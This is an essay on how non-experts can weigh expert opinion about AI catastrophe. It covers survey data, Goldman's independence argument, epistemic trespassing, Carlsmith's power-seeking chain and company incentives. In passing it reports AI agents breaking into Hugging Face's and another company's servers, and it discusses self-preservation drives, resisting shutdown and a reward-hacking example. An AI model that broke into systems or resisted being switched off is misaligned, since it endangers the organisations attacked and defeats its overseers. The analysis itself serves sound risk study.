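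Two experts' opinions are conditionally independent if they are linked only through the truth of the matter, not through copying or a common source. Such experts can still agree, so agreement alone is not a sign of copying. For example, two people who watch a robbery from different windows will usually give similar accounts because both saw the same robbery, but neither will repeat the other's mistakes.

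Expert Y's agreement with expert X can add evidence even if Y is only partly independent of X. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y might run a separate experiment, or Y might hear X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. In the second case, Y's agreement counts even though Y got the idea from X, because Y would have caught some of X's errors.

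### Ten experts, or one expert ten times

Suppose a novice gives a claim a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and each expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. The novice's probability after hearing several endorsements depends heavily on how the experts are connected.

| Who has spoken | Combined likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experts in favour | 2 multiplied by itself ten times = 1,024 | about 99% |
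| One expert in favour and nine who copy that expert | 2 | about 18% |
| One expert in favour and nine who are partly independent, each adding a ratio of 1.2 | about 10.3 | about 53% |
| Three independent experts in favour, and one expert with a hundred followers against | 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4 | about 31% |

In the last case, the opponents outnumber the supporters by 101 to 3, but the novice should still find the claim more probable than before. The leader's opinion halves the odds, and the hundred followers add no further evidence, while the three independent experts together multiply the odds by eight.

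Goldman thinks a novice may be justified in siding with the majority when almost all experts agree. But most disputes divide experts more evenly, and then the smaller group's view can be stronger evidence if its members are more reliable or more independent. For example, he would not advise a novice to side with creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

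### Can followers ever add evidence?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle is not true in general. Under this principle, a second opinion that depends entirely on the first should not change a listener's belief at all. Coady also argues that Goldman's formal argument for the principle relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

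Followers can sometimes seem to add evidence. Suppose ten doctors all take one surgeon's advice about their own operations. None of them has checked the surgeon's latest recommendation, but they chose this surgeon over many others, and they are better at choosing surgeons than a patient is. Goldman's formula can allow for this. Careful doctors would be less likely to follow a surgeon who was often wrong, so their agreement is more likely if the advice is good. A novice therefore needs to know both whether the experts are following someone and how they chose that person.

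Coady does find an important truth behind Goldman's principle, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Imagine two restaurants side by side. The first two diners have each heard that the left one is better, so they go in. The third has heard that the right one is better, but sees two people on the left and joins them, and everyone afterwards does the same. Fifty diners may then have chosen the left restaurant because of two tips, although each behaved sensibly. Coady ends with a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts.

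The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should presume that experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence against it. Pollock's general rule was that people may treat a factor they know nothing about as irrelevant to a probability. A novice who doesn't know whether one expert's opinion affects another's may therefore count each expert separately.

Goldman replied that this is a poor starting assumption. Even if neither expert has influenced the other, people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person or group, and novices can know this. He seems right about most sciences. For AI risk the disagreement hardly matters, because Pollock's presumption holds only in the absence of contrary evidence, and there is plenty of evidence that experts on AI risk have influenced one another.

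### The extinction statement of 2023

Before this year's, the best-known list of worried experts was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023. In a single sentence, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

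The statement was good evidence against the then-common belief that nobody who understood AI took the danger seriously. One eminent signatory would have been enough to refute that, so it did not matter whether the signatories were independent. The list is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Everyone signed the same sentence, which gave no probability, and people who signed after publication could see who had signed before them. Three hundred signatures would also be stronger evidence if the organisers had approached four hundred researchers than if they had approached thirty thousand. A survey avoids some of these problems because it also records the answers of people who are not worried.

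### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 738 researchers answered in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15 percent of those it reached took part.

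Every respondent was asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. These three questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so an answer of 5 percent includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

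| What the 2023 question asked about | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

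The answers are fairly consistent, but one pair doesn't make sense. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Yet the group that answered about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the group that answered about AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 percent is therefore too small to carry much meaning. (The survey's predictions of dates changed with the wording too.)

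Individual answers varied widely. On the general question about extinction, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of the 671 people asked about other people's worries, 55 percent attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

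AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the results, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Because 85 percent of the people invited to take Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* did not answer, those who did may be unusual. A reader commenting on the survey suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had never opened it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

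In theory, nonresponse could have a large effect on the result. Of those who answered the general extinction question, 47 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If no nonrespondents would have put it that high, the true share would be about 7 percent. If they were half as likely as respondents to do so, it would be about 27 percent.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The organisers paid respondents, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in annoyance when extinction came up. Some of the biases the organisers could measure were small or would have lowered the survey's estimate of the risk. For example, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did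 gave higher estimates.

The best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the overall figure is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans. But this also makes the figure less informative, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to have independent evidence about it. Some may have repeated what they had heard, and others may have chosen 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

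An audience can be far less representative than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used slightly different wording to ask people at an event at Harvard, who had chosen to spend their time on the subject, about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their mean estimate before the event began was 50.5 percent.

### Surveys that asked something else

How alarmed researchers seem depends on the survey question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported worries that researchers had described in their own words. Of the answers, 8.8 percent concerned misinformation and 7.1 percent concerned jobs, and the organisation concluded that the researchers were not concerned about extinction. This need not conflict with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for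 a number and still mention fake videos when asked what worries them.

Grace and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36 percent of whom agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question did not measure how likely they thought this was.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. This seems more alarming, but a catastrophe here could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars. An expert could expect a cyberattack that expensive and still think human extinction almost impossible.

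That study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and learn between rounds how the group answered. This can help them correct mistakes, but it also makes their final answers less independent. The first-round answers are therefore better for counting separate opinions.

Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed AI Impacts' general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was about 10 percent. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including articles about AI risk and probably reports of AI Impacts' survey, so the models' answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions.

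### How separate are the voices on each side?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his post prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to issue their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher.

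This apparent cascade may have been people speaking up rather than changing their minds. Coxon wrote that senior researchers sounded more measured in the press than in private. If that is true, many of them were worried before the post appeared, and a novice can learn little from its timing about how they became worried. Their opinions could still have a common source. People at the same company see the same tests and hear the same arguments, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

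Opinions appear to vary with employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. The companies may attract people who already expect rapid progress, persuade them after they arrive, or show them evidence that academics lack. In each case, ten colleagues at one company should count as fewer than ten independent opinions. But 20 of the 25, including people from both groups, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Agreement between groups that usually differ is harder to explain by shared employment.

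The best-known outside scientists are connected as well. Hinton and Bengio both publicly voiced their fears in the spring of 2023, after seeing the same new generation of chatbots. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs. He disagrees with both of them, so a shared education did not settle the question for him. Arguments also have common origins. The Talking Points Memo commentator found that the footnotes of a RAND report kept leading back to the same few authors.

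The 2023 survey is some evidence that the worry extends beyond one group of researchers. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent among researchers in industry and in universities, and among people who earned their first degrees in the United States, Europe and Asia. These groups have different employers and mostly different teachers, though nearly all of them had seen the same year of headlines about ChatGPT.

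Sceptics are not obviously more independent. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay together at the same university, so their views count as closer to one opinion than two, and people who cite the essay add little unless they have tested its argument. Academics who doubt that AI is dangerous also share colleagues and habits of thought. But LeCun's main argument concerns the limits of present AI systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Either argument could be wrong without weakening the other, so LeCun's agreement with Narayanan and Kapoor counts for more under Goldman's formula.

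Newer polls raise the same difficulty. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic than the current or a faster pace. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. If opinion did shift because researchers had all read about the Hugging Face break-in, the shift reflects many people's judgments of a single event, and a novice should count that event only once, however many researchers it alarmed.

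A change of mind by someone who had reasons to resist it is stronger evidence than another signature from someone already worried. Altman had argued for faster development until the break-in led him to say the industry might need to pace itself, and Bengio had spent years playing down the warnings he now repeats. A public reversal by LeCun would be stronger evidence of danger than a hundred more names on an open letter. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic because they had concluded the danger was small would be similarly strong evidence against it.

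## Which experts are experts on AI catastrophe?

Even a hundred independent opinions are worth little if they come from experts on something else. Nearly everyone the public hears from on AI risk is an expert on some part of it, and a novice has to work out which part.

### Skill at building and knowledge of failure

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Training a model that can find an unknown software flaw takes different knowledge from predicting where it will go once it escapes, or recognising its attack on a company's own systems.

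Much simpler systems surprise their makers too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) mentions a system that researchers trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick on its end instead of stacking it.

Grundmann, following Goldman, distinguishes performative experts, who are good at doing something, from cognitive experts, who are good at judging what is true. A footballer who scores thirty goals a season may be unable to judge which clubs will go bankrupt. AI engineers are performative experts at training models and cognitive experts on many questions about them, such as why the brick system went wrong. This does not make them experts on how a hospital would cope if a model attacked its computers.

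The same gap appears in other fields. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva discusses the lockdowns that governments adopted in spring 2020 on the advice of epidemiologists. Epidemiologists knew how a lockdown would slow infections. But whether to impose one also depended on the harm to businesses and to people living alone, which was outside their field, and on how to weigh that harm against the lives saved, which is a question of values. Fileva concludes that even unanimous epidemiologists would not have had an expert opinion on the whole question. Similarly, an AI builder who says that the technology's benefits justify its risk is answering a question that their expertise only partly covers.

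### Epistemic trespassing

An epistemic trespasser is an expert who passes judgment outside their own field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Linus Pauling as its leading example. Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

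For Ballantyne, experts have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers judge those questions while lacking one or both. Pauling is an obvious case, but Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Questions about AI catastrophe draw on at least as wide a mix of fields. A neural network researcher trespasses when judging how fast engineers could restore a power grid after an attack, as does a grid engineer when judging how capable next year's models will be. Since a single probability of catastrophe depends on judgments from many fields, almost anyone who gives one is trespassing in at least one of them.

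Trespassers can defend themselves by showing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer might say of astrology, or that their own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne expects many to argue instead that their skills carry over, but psychologists have found that skills often don't. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who lack knowledge of a subject also tend not to notice what they are missing, so a trespasser's confidence is a poor sign of competence.

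Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or narrow their claims. They can also make a claim conditional. An AI developer might say that certain attacks will become easy if defenders cannot repair software flaws as fast as models find them, and leave security researchers to judge whether defenders can.

Some writers think Ballantyne is too strict. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. AI safety researchers, for example, could claim the whole subject and dismiss every critic as an intruder. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. Novices can look for signs of this deference. An AI researcher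 who discusses engineered viruses and names the virologists she relies on deserves more trust than one who has worked everything out alone.

### Understanding a field without working in it

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and came to discuss technical physics with them as they did with one another. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team had learned enough about noise from tests on a 40-metre prototype to build detectors four kilometres long. But Collins could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics, as a reviewer in American Scientist pointed out.

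Collins and Robert Evans call his ability interactional expertise, which means knowing a field's language well enough to make technical judgments without being able to do the work. People with contributory expertise can do the work and add to it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose that in principle no test that uses language alone can distinguish the two kinds of expert. They tested this with blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. They were surprised not to find a point at which the idea failed.

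By this standard, a philosopher or policy researcher who has spent years in conversation with AI builders may be able to judge a technical claim about AI as well as a builder can. Interactional expertise comes from long immersion in practitioners' talk, so reading about AI is not enough. It decays without that contact, which is a serious problem in a field that changes every few months. Collins and Evans warn that calling someone an interactional expert does not justify their joining technical debates without separate grounds for thinking they have the expertise.

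Some people have contributory expertise but no credentials. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists advised the local sheep farmers. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about where sheep graze and how rainwater behaves on the hills. The scientists needed this knowledge but were reluctant to learn it from the farmers. People who restore hospital computers after attacks may know similarly useful things about AI catastrophe, although few of them have published on it.

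### Whom to ask about each link

There may be no expert on the whole of AI catastrophe, but a novice can divide the claim into parts that do have experts. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument has six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that people still want to use; (4) some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans; (5) humanity will lose all its power to them; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. A shorter argument with four steps makes it easier to see which experts to ask.

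| Link | People with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe | Builders, and outside scientists who test models |
| Such systems pursue goals that nobody intended | Researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour, inside and outside the companies |
| Safeguards fail to stop them | Security researchers, and the people who run data centres, banks and power grids |
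| A disaster follows | Biologists, emergency planners and risk analysts |

The last two links lie mostly outside AI research, and knowing how to train a model gives a builder little insight into them. Carlsmith points out that a system that is very good at hacking could still fail, because its success depends on the defences of its time. Developing new weapons could take laboratories, workers and many months. A frightening failure that people contain could also lead to recalls, new laws or bans.

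In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated each of 24 kinds of risk as a whole, not the separate steps that lead to each disaster. Someone rating cyberattacks therefore had to consider what AI will be able to do, how well defenders will respond and how much damage will follow.

Suppose a novice asks the right people about each link and gets these answers. There is an 80 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that such systems pursue dangerous goals that nobody intended. If they do, there is a 40 percent chance that safeguards fail, and if those fail, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The figures are invented, and the chance that all four things happen is:

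0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent

The novice can now see how much depends on each group by changing one answer at a time.

| Answer that changes | From | To | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders, on capability | 0.8 | 1 | 3.0% |
| Researchers on training, on unintended goals | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.8% |
| Security researchers, on safeguards | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Biologists and planners, on disaster | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7.2% |

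Builders probably know most about how capable AI will become, but even if they were certain that very capable AI will arrive, the total risk would rise only from 2.4 to 3 percent. Lowering the probability of its arrival to 0.1 would cut the total to 0.3 percent, so someone who doubts that it will arrive has much more to learn from builders on this question than someone who already expects it.

### Can a long chain make the danger look too small?

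Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this kind of calculation often misleads people. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and multiplied these to get about a 2 percent chance overall. When Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

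Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy and says it involves three mistakes. People forget that each stage's probability should assume that every earlier stage has happened, or they fail to imagine how different the world would then look. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

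The first fault could easily affect the invented example. If safeguards have failed, the systems have already defeated people trying to stop them, so they are probably more formidable than the biologists and planners assumed. Raising the last probability from 0.25 to 0.6 for that reason would bring the total to about 5.8 percent.

Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies as an example of what not to do. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier stages, and that he wanted to see more cases before calling the method a fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if the probabilities are right.

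The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the same defence after multiplying the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80 percent that they can then defeat humanity. Max Harms, a researcher at the AI alignment non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that calling the stages conditional does not guarantee that someone has imagined each one properly. Harms also showed that multiplying stages can exaggerate a danger. If people have a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence each year, they have a 63 percent chance of dying at some point in a century.

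The second fault Yudkowsky describes applies to any single chain of conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which every condition must hold, with one by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, in which any of several conditions is enough. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2.4 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 7 percent. One such route would be terrorists using an obedient AI system to make a weapon, since the system wouldn't need to have unintended goals. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report's reasoning but called its original estimate of at least 5 percent "much too low". Carlsmith later raised it to more than 10 percent.

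Breaking a claim into parts is therefore more useful for finding the right experts than for calculating a final probability. If a novice multiplies the probabilities of the parts, it is safest to read the result as an estimate for one route to catastrophe.

### What AI researchers know about safety research

The second link, unintended goals, has its own specialists, and many other AI researchers know little of their work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and estimated that about 10 percent replied. Academics made up 66 percent of the respondents, industry staff 16 percent, and safety researchers only 9 percent, or at most ten people.

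Field asked experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very different AI systems may pursue the same ones. For example, a system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess would both be more likely to succeed if nobody switched them off and they had more computing power.

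Sixty-three percent of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The figure was 58 percent for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) and 33 percent for the alignment problem (the general difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

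The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This second group knew more about safety research than the first and slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

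In the best-known result, 77 percent of respondents (78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker than it sounds, because 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that many people worry too much.

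### Does study cause worry, or worry cause study?

In Field's survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Of the people who knew the idea of scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

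Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If studying the subject reveals a real danger, the most worried group is also the best informed, and a novice should give that group's opinion extra weight.

The causation could also run the other way. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers and go into safety research, while people who find the first few arguments weak work on something else. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which few people would join if they didn't take the subject seriously. Similarly, astrologers know more about astrology than anyone else and are more likely to believe in it, but their belief is little evidence that it works.

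A third factor, the expectation that AI will soon surpass the best human scientists, could lead people both to worry about AI and to read about its dangers, even if the reading doesn't change how worried they are. When asked whether existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, safety researchers gave an average agreement of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for industry staff. These differences also suggest that some of the disagreement was about capability, the link on which safety researchers have no special authority.

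Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the passages had an effect. This counts a little against the idea that studying the subject makes people worry. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from studying for months.

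Researchers who don't know the term "instrumental convergence" may also still know the idea, since 51 percent of respondents agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation. The idea is also open to dispute. Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI system reach many goals, but denies that the system would therefore seize power at humanity's expense. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the leading arguments do not show that AI systems will lack such restraints to a catastrophic degree. As part of his evidence, he cites a chatbot that was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and that refused and gave good moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how an AI agent behaves when it is pursuing a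 goal, but his main argument does not depend on it. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence has missed an important debate, but someone who knows the debate well could still reject the conclusion that AI systems would seize power.

A better experiment could test whether studying AI safety makes people worried or worried people choose to study it. Researchers could recruit several hundred machine learning specialists who have not studied AI safety, pay them to take a course lasting a few months, and randomly assign them to study either AI safety or an unrelated subject. The safety course would have to include critics such as Thorstad. The researchers would measure everyone's concern before the course, just after it and a year later, and track who dropped out. If concern rose more in the safety group, study would be causing some of the worry. If it didn't, but the people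 who kept reading about safety afterwards were those who had been worried at the start, self-selection would be the better explanation.

Even a rise in concern might show only that the course was persuasive. To check whether it taught something true, the organisers could ask both groups to predict the results of safety tests that nobody had yet run, such as how often a new model would resist being switched off. If the safety group became more worried and also predicted the results better, novices would have a good reason to trust that group more on how AI systems behave, though not on whether a hospital or a power grid could withstand them.

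## How much should builders' interests and inside knowledge change the weight of their word?

People who know the right subject can still have reasons to slant what they say about it. A builder may own shares in the company whose models they describe, and a critic's salary may come from donors who fear those models. The builder may also have watched a model do something that no outsider has seen. A novice listening to a builder often has to allow for both interests and private knowledge, since interests usually make testimony weaker evidence and private knowledge can make it stronger.

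Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice should trust the rival. One of Goldman's examples is an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in lawsuits. This expert needs to perform well to be hired again, and may sincerely drift towards the defence's view.

As evidence he cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

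The gap does not measure dishonesty, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, or may leave disappointing studies unpublished. But if the drugs were equally good in both groups, the non-profits judged them correctly, and the companies' reports never criticised a good drug, then of every 100 drugs in the companies' reports, 38 deserved an unfavourable conclusion and only 5 received one. The other 33 were bad drugs that went uncriticised, or 87 percent of the bad drugs (33 ÷ 38). A company report without criticism is therefore only weak evidence that a drug is good, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 (1 ÷ 0.87). An unfavourable company report would be much stronger evidence that a drug is bad, since on these assumptions only bad drugs received one.

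Philosophers who study testimony have mostly written about speakers with no reason to mislead anyone, such as a stranger giving directions. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks much of modern life instead involves "strategic expertise contexts", in which an expert knows far more than the listener, both of them know it, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. A doctor explaining why an operation went wrong and a scientist asking for a grant are both in this position. Experts in such contexts can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to mention.

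### What a motive does to the arithmetic

Suppose builders call their systems safe 90 percent of the time when the systems are safe and 70 percent of the time when they are dangerous, because reassurance helps sales. A reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of safety (0.9 ÷ 0.7), so a listener learns little from it. Otherwise the builders give a warning, which happens in 10 percent of safe cases and 30 percent of dangerous ones, so a warning has a ratio of 3 in favour of danger.

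But builders may also benefit from warning, perhaps because warnings attract attention or lead to laws that hurt competitors. Suppose builders warn 50 percent of the time when the systems are dangerous and 40 percent of the time when the systems are safe. The ratio for a warning then falls to 1.25. The table shows the effect on a listener who initially puts the probability of danger at 10 percent.

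| What pays | What the builders say | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance only | "Safe" | about 1.3 for safety | about 8% |
| Reassurance only | "Dangerous" | 3 for danger | 25% |
| Warnings as well | "Safe" | 1.2 for safety | about 8.5% |
| Warnings as well | "Dangerous" | 1.25 for danger | about 12% |

Even when builders benefit from warning about their systems, a warning is still weak evidence of danger. It could be evidence of safety only if builders warned more often when their systems were safe, which would be strange. So a motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a warning less weight, but not to conclude that the danger is unreal.

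A listener may not know whether builders profit from warnings. If it seems equally likely that they do or don't, builders would warn 40 percent of the time on average if there is danger and 25 percent if there is not, a ratio of 1.6. This is much closer to the ratio of 1.25 for builders who profit from warnings than to the ratio of 3 for those who don't, because builders who profit would issue most of the warnings.

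### Why would a company call its own product dangerous?

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each further step. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that most businesses have always fought restrictions on competition. They think AI companies that ask for such restrictions are admitting they do not trust themselves or each other.

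On this reading, the calls are testimony against interest, meaning statements that harm the speaker's own interests, which people seldom make unless they believe them. When the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described their new position as safety before growth, even at a cost.

However, a leading company gives up less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, so the sacrifices it makes alone are better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and waited six weeks before starting to train the next one. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in this industry, though it is shorter than the 60 to 90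 days between models that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

The warnings can also be read as marketing, because a model too dangerous to release sounds like a very good model. On the same day as the three companies' calls, Anthropic made an announcement that was both a warning and a boast, disclosing that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

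Amodei's own account of his strategy gives some support to this reading. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract recruits and so push competitors to copy them. He writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of such a practice, and that customers and the press sometimes respond the same way. If so, a reputation for caution has commercial value. Amodei also thinks the strategy works better for the company in the lead, so his beliefs about safety give him a reason to seek the lead, which his investors want anyway. He would find it harder than most people to notice if those beliefs were false, though this incentive does not make them false.

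Marketing does not explain everything the companies have said. Admitting that its agents broke into another company's servers makes it harder for a company to sell them to a hospital. Coxon also wrote that senior researchers sound more measured in the press than in private, whereas alarm meant as advertising should be strongest in public. Talking Points Memo's commentator, who distrusts most writers on AI risk, has heard from a significant number of senior people in the industry that they are making decisions the public should be making.

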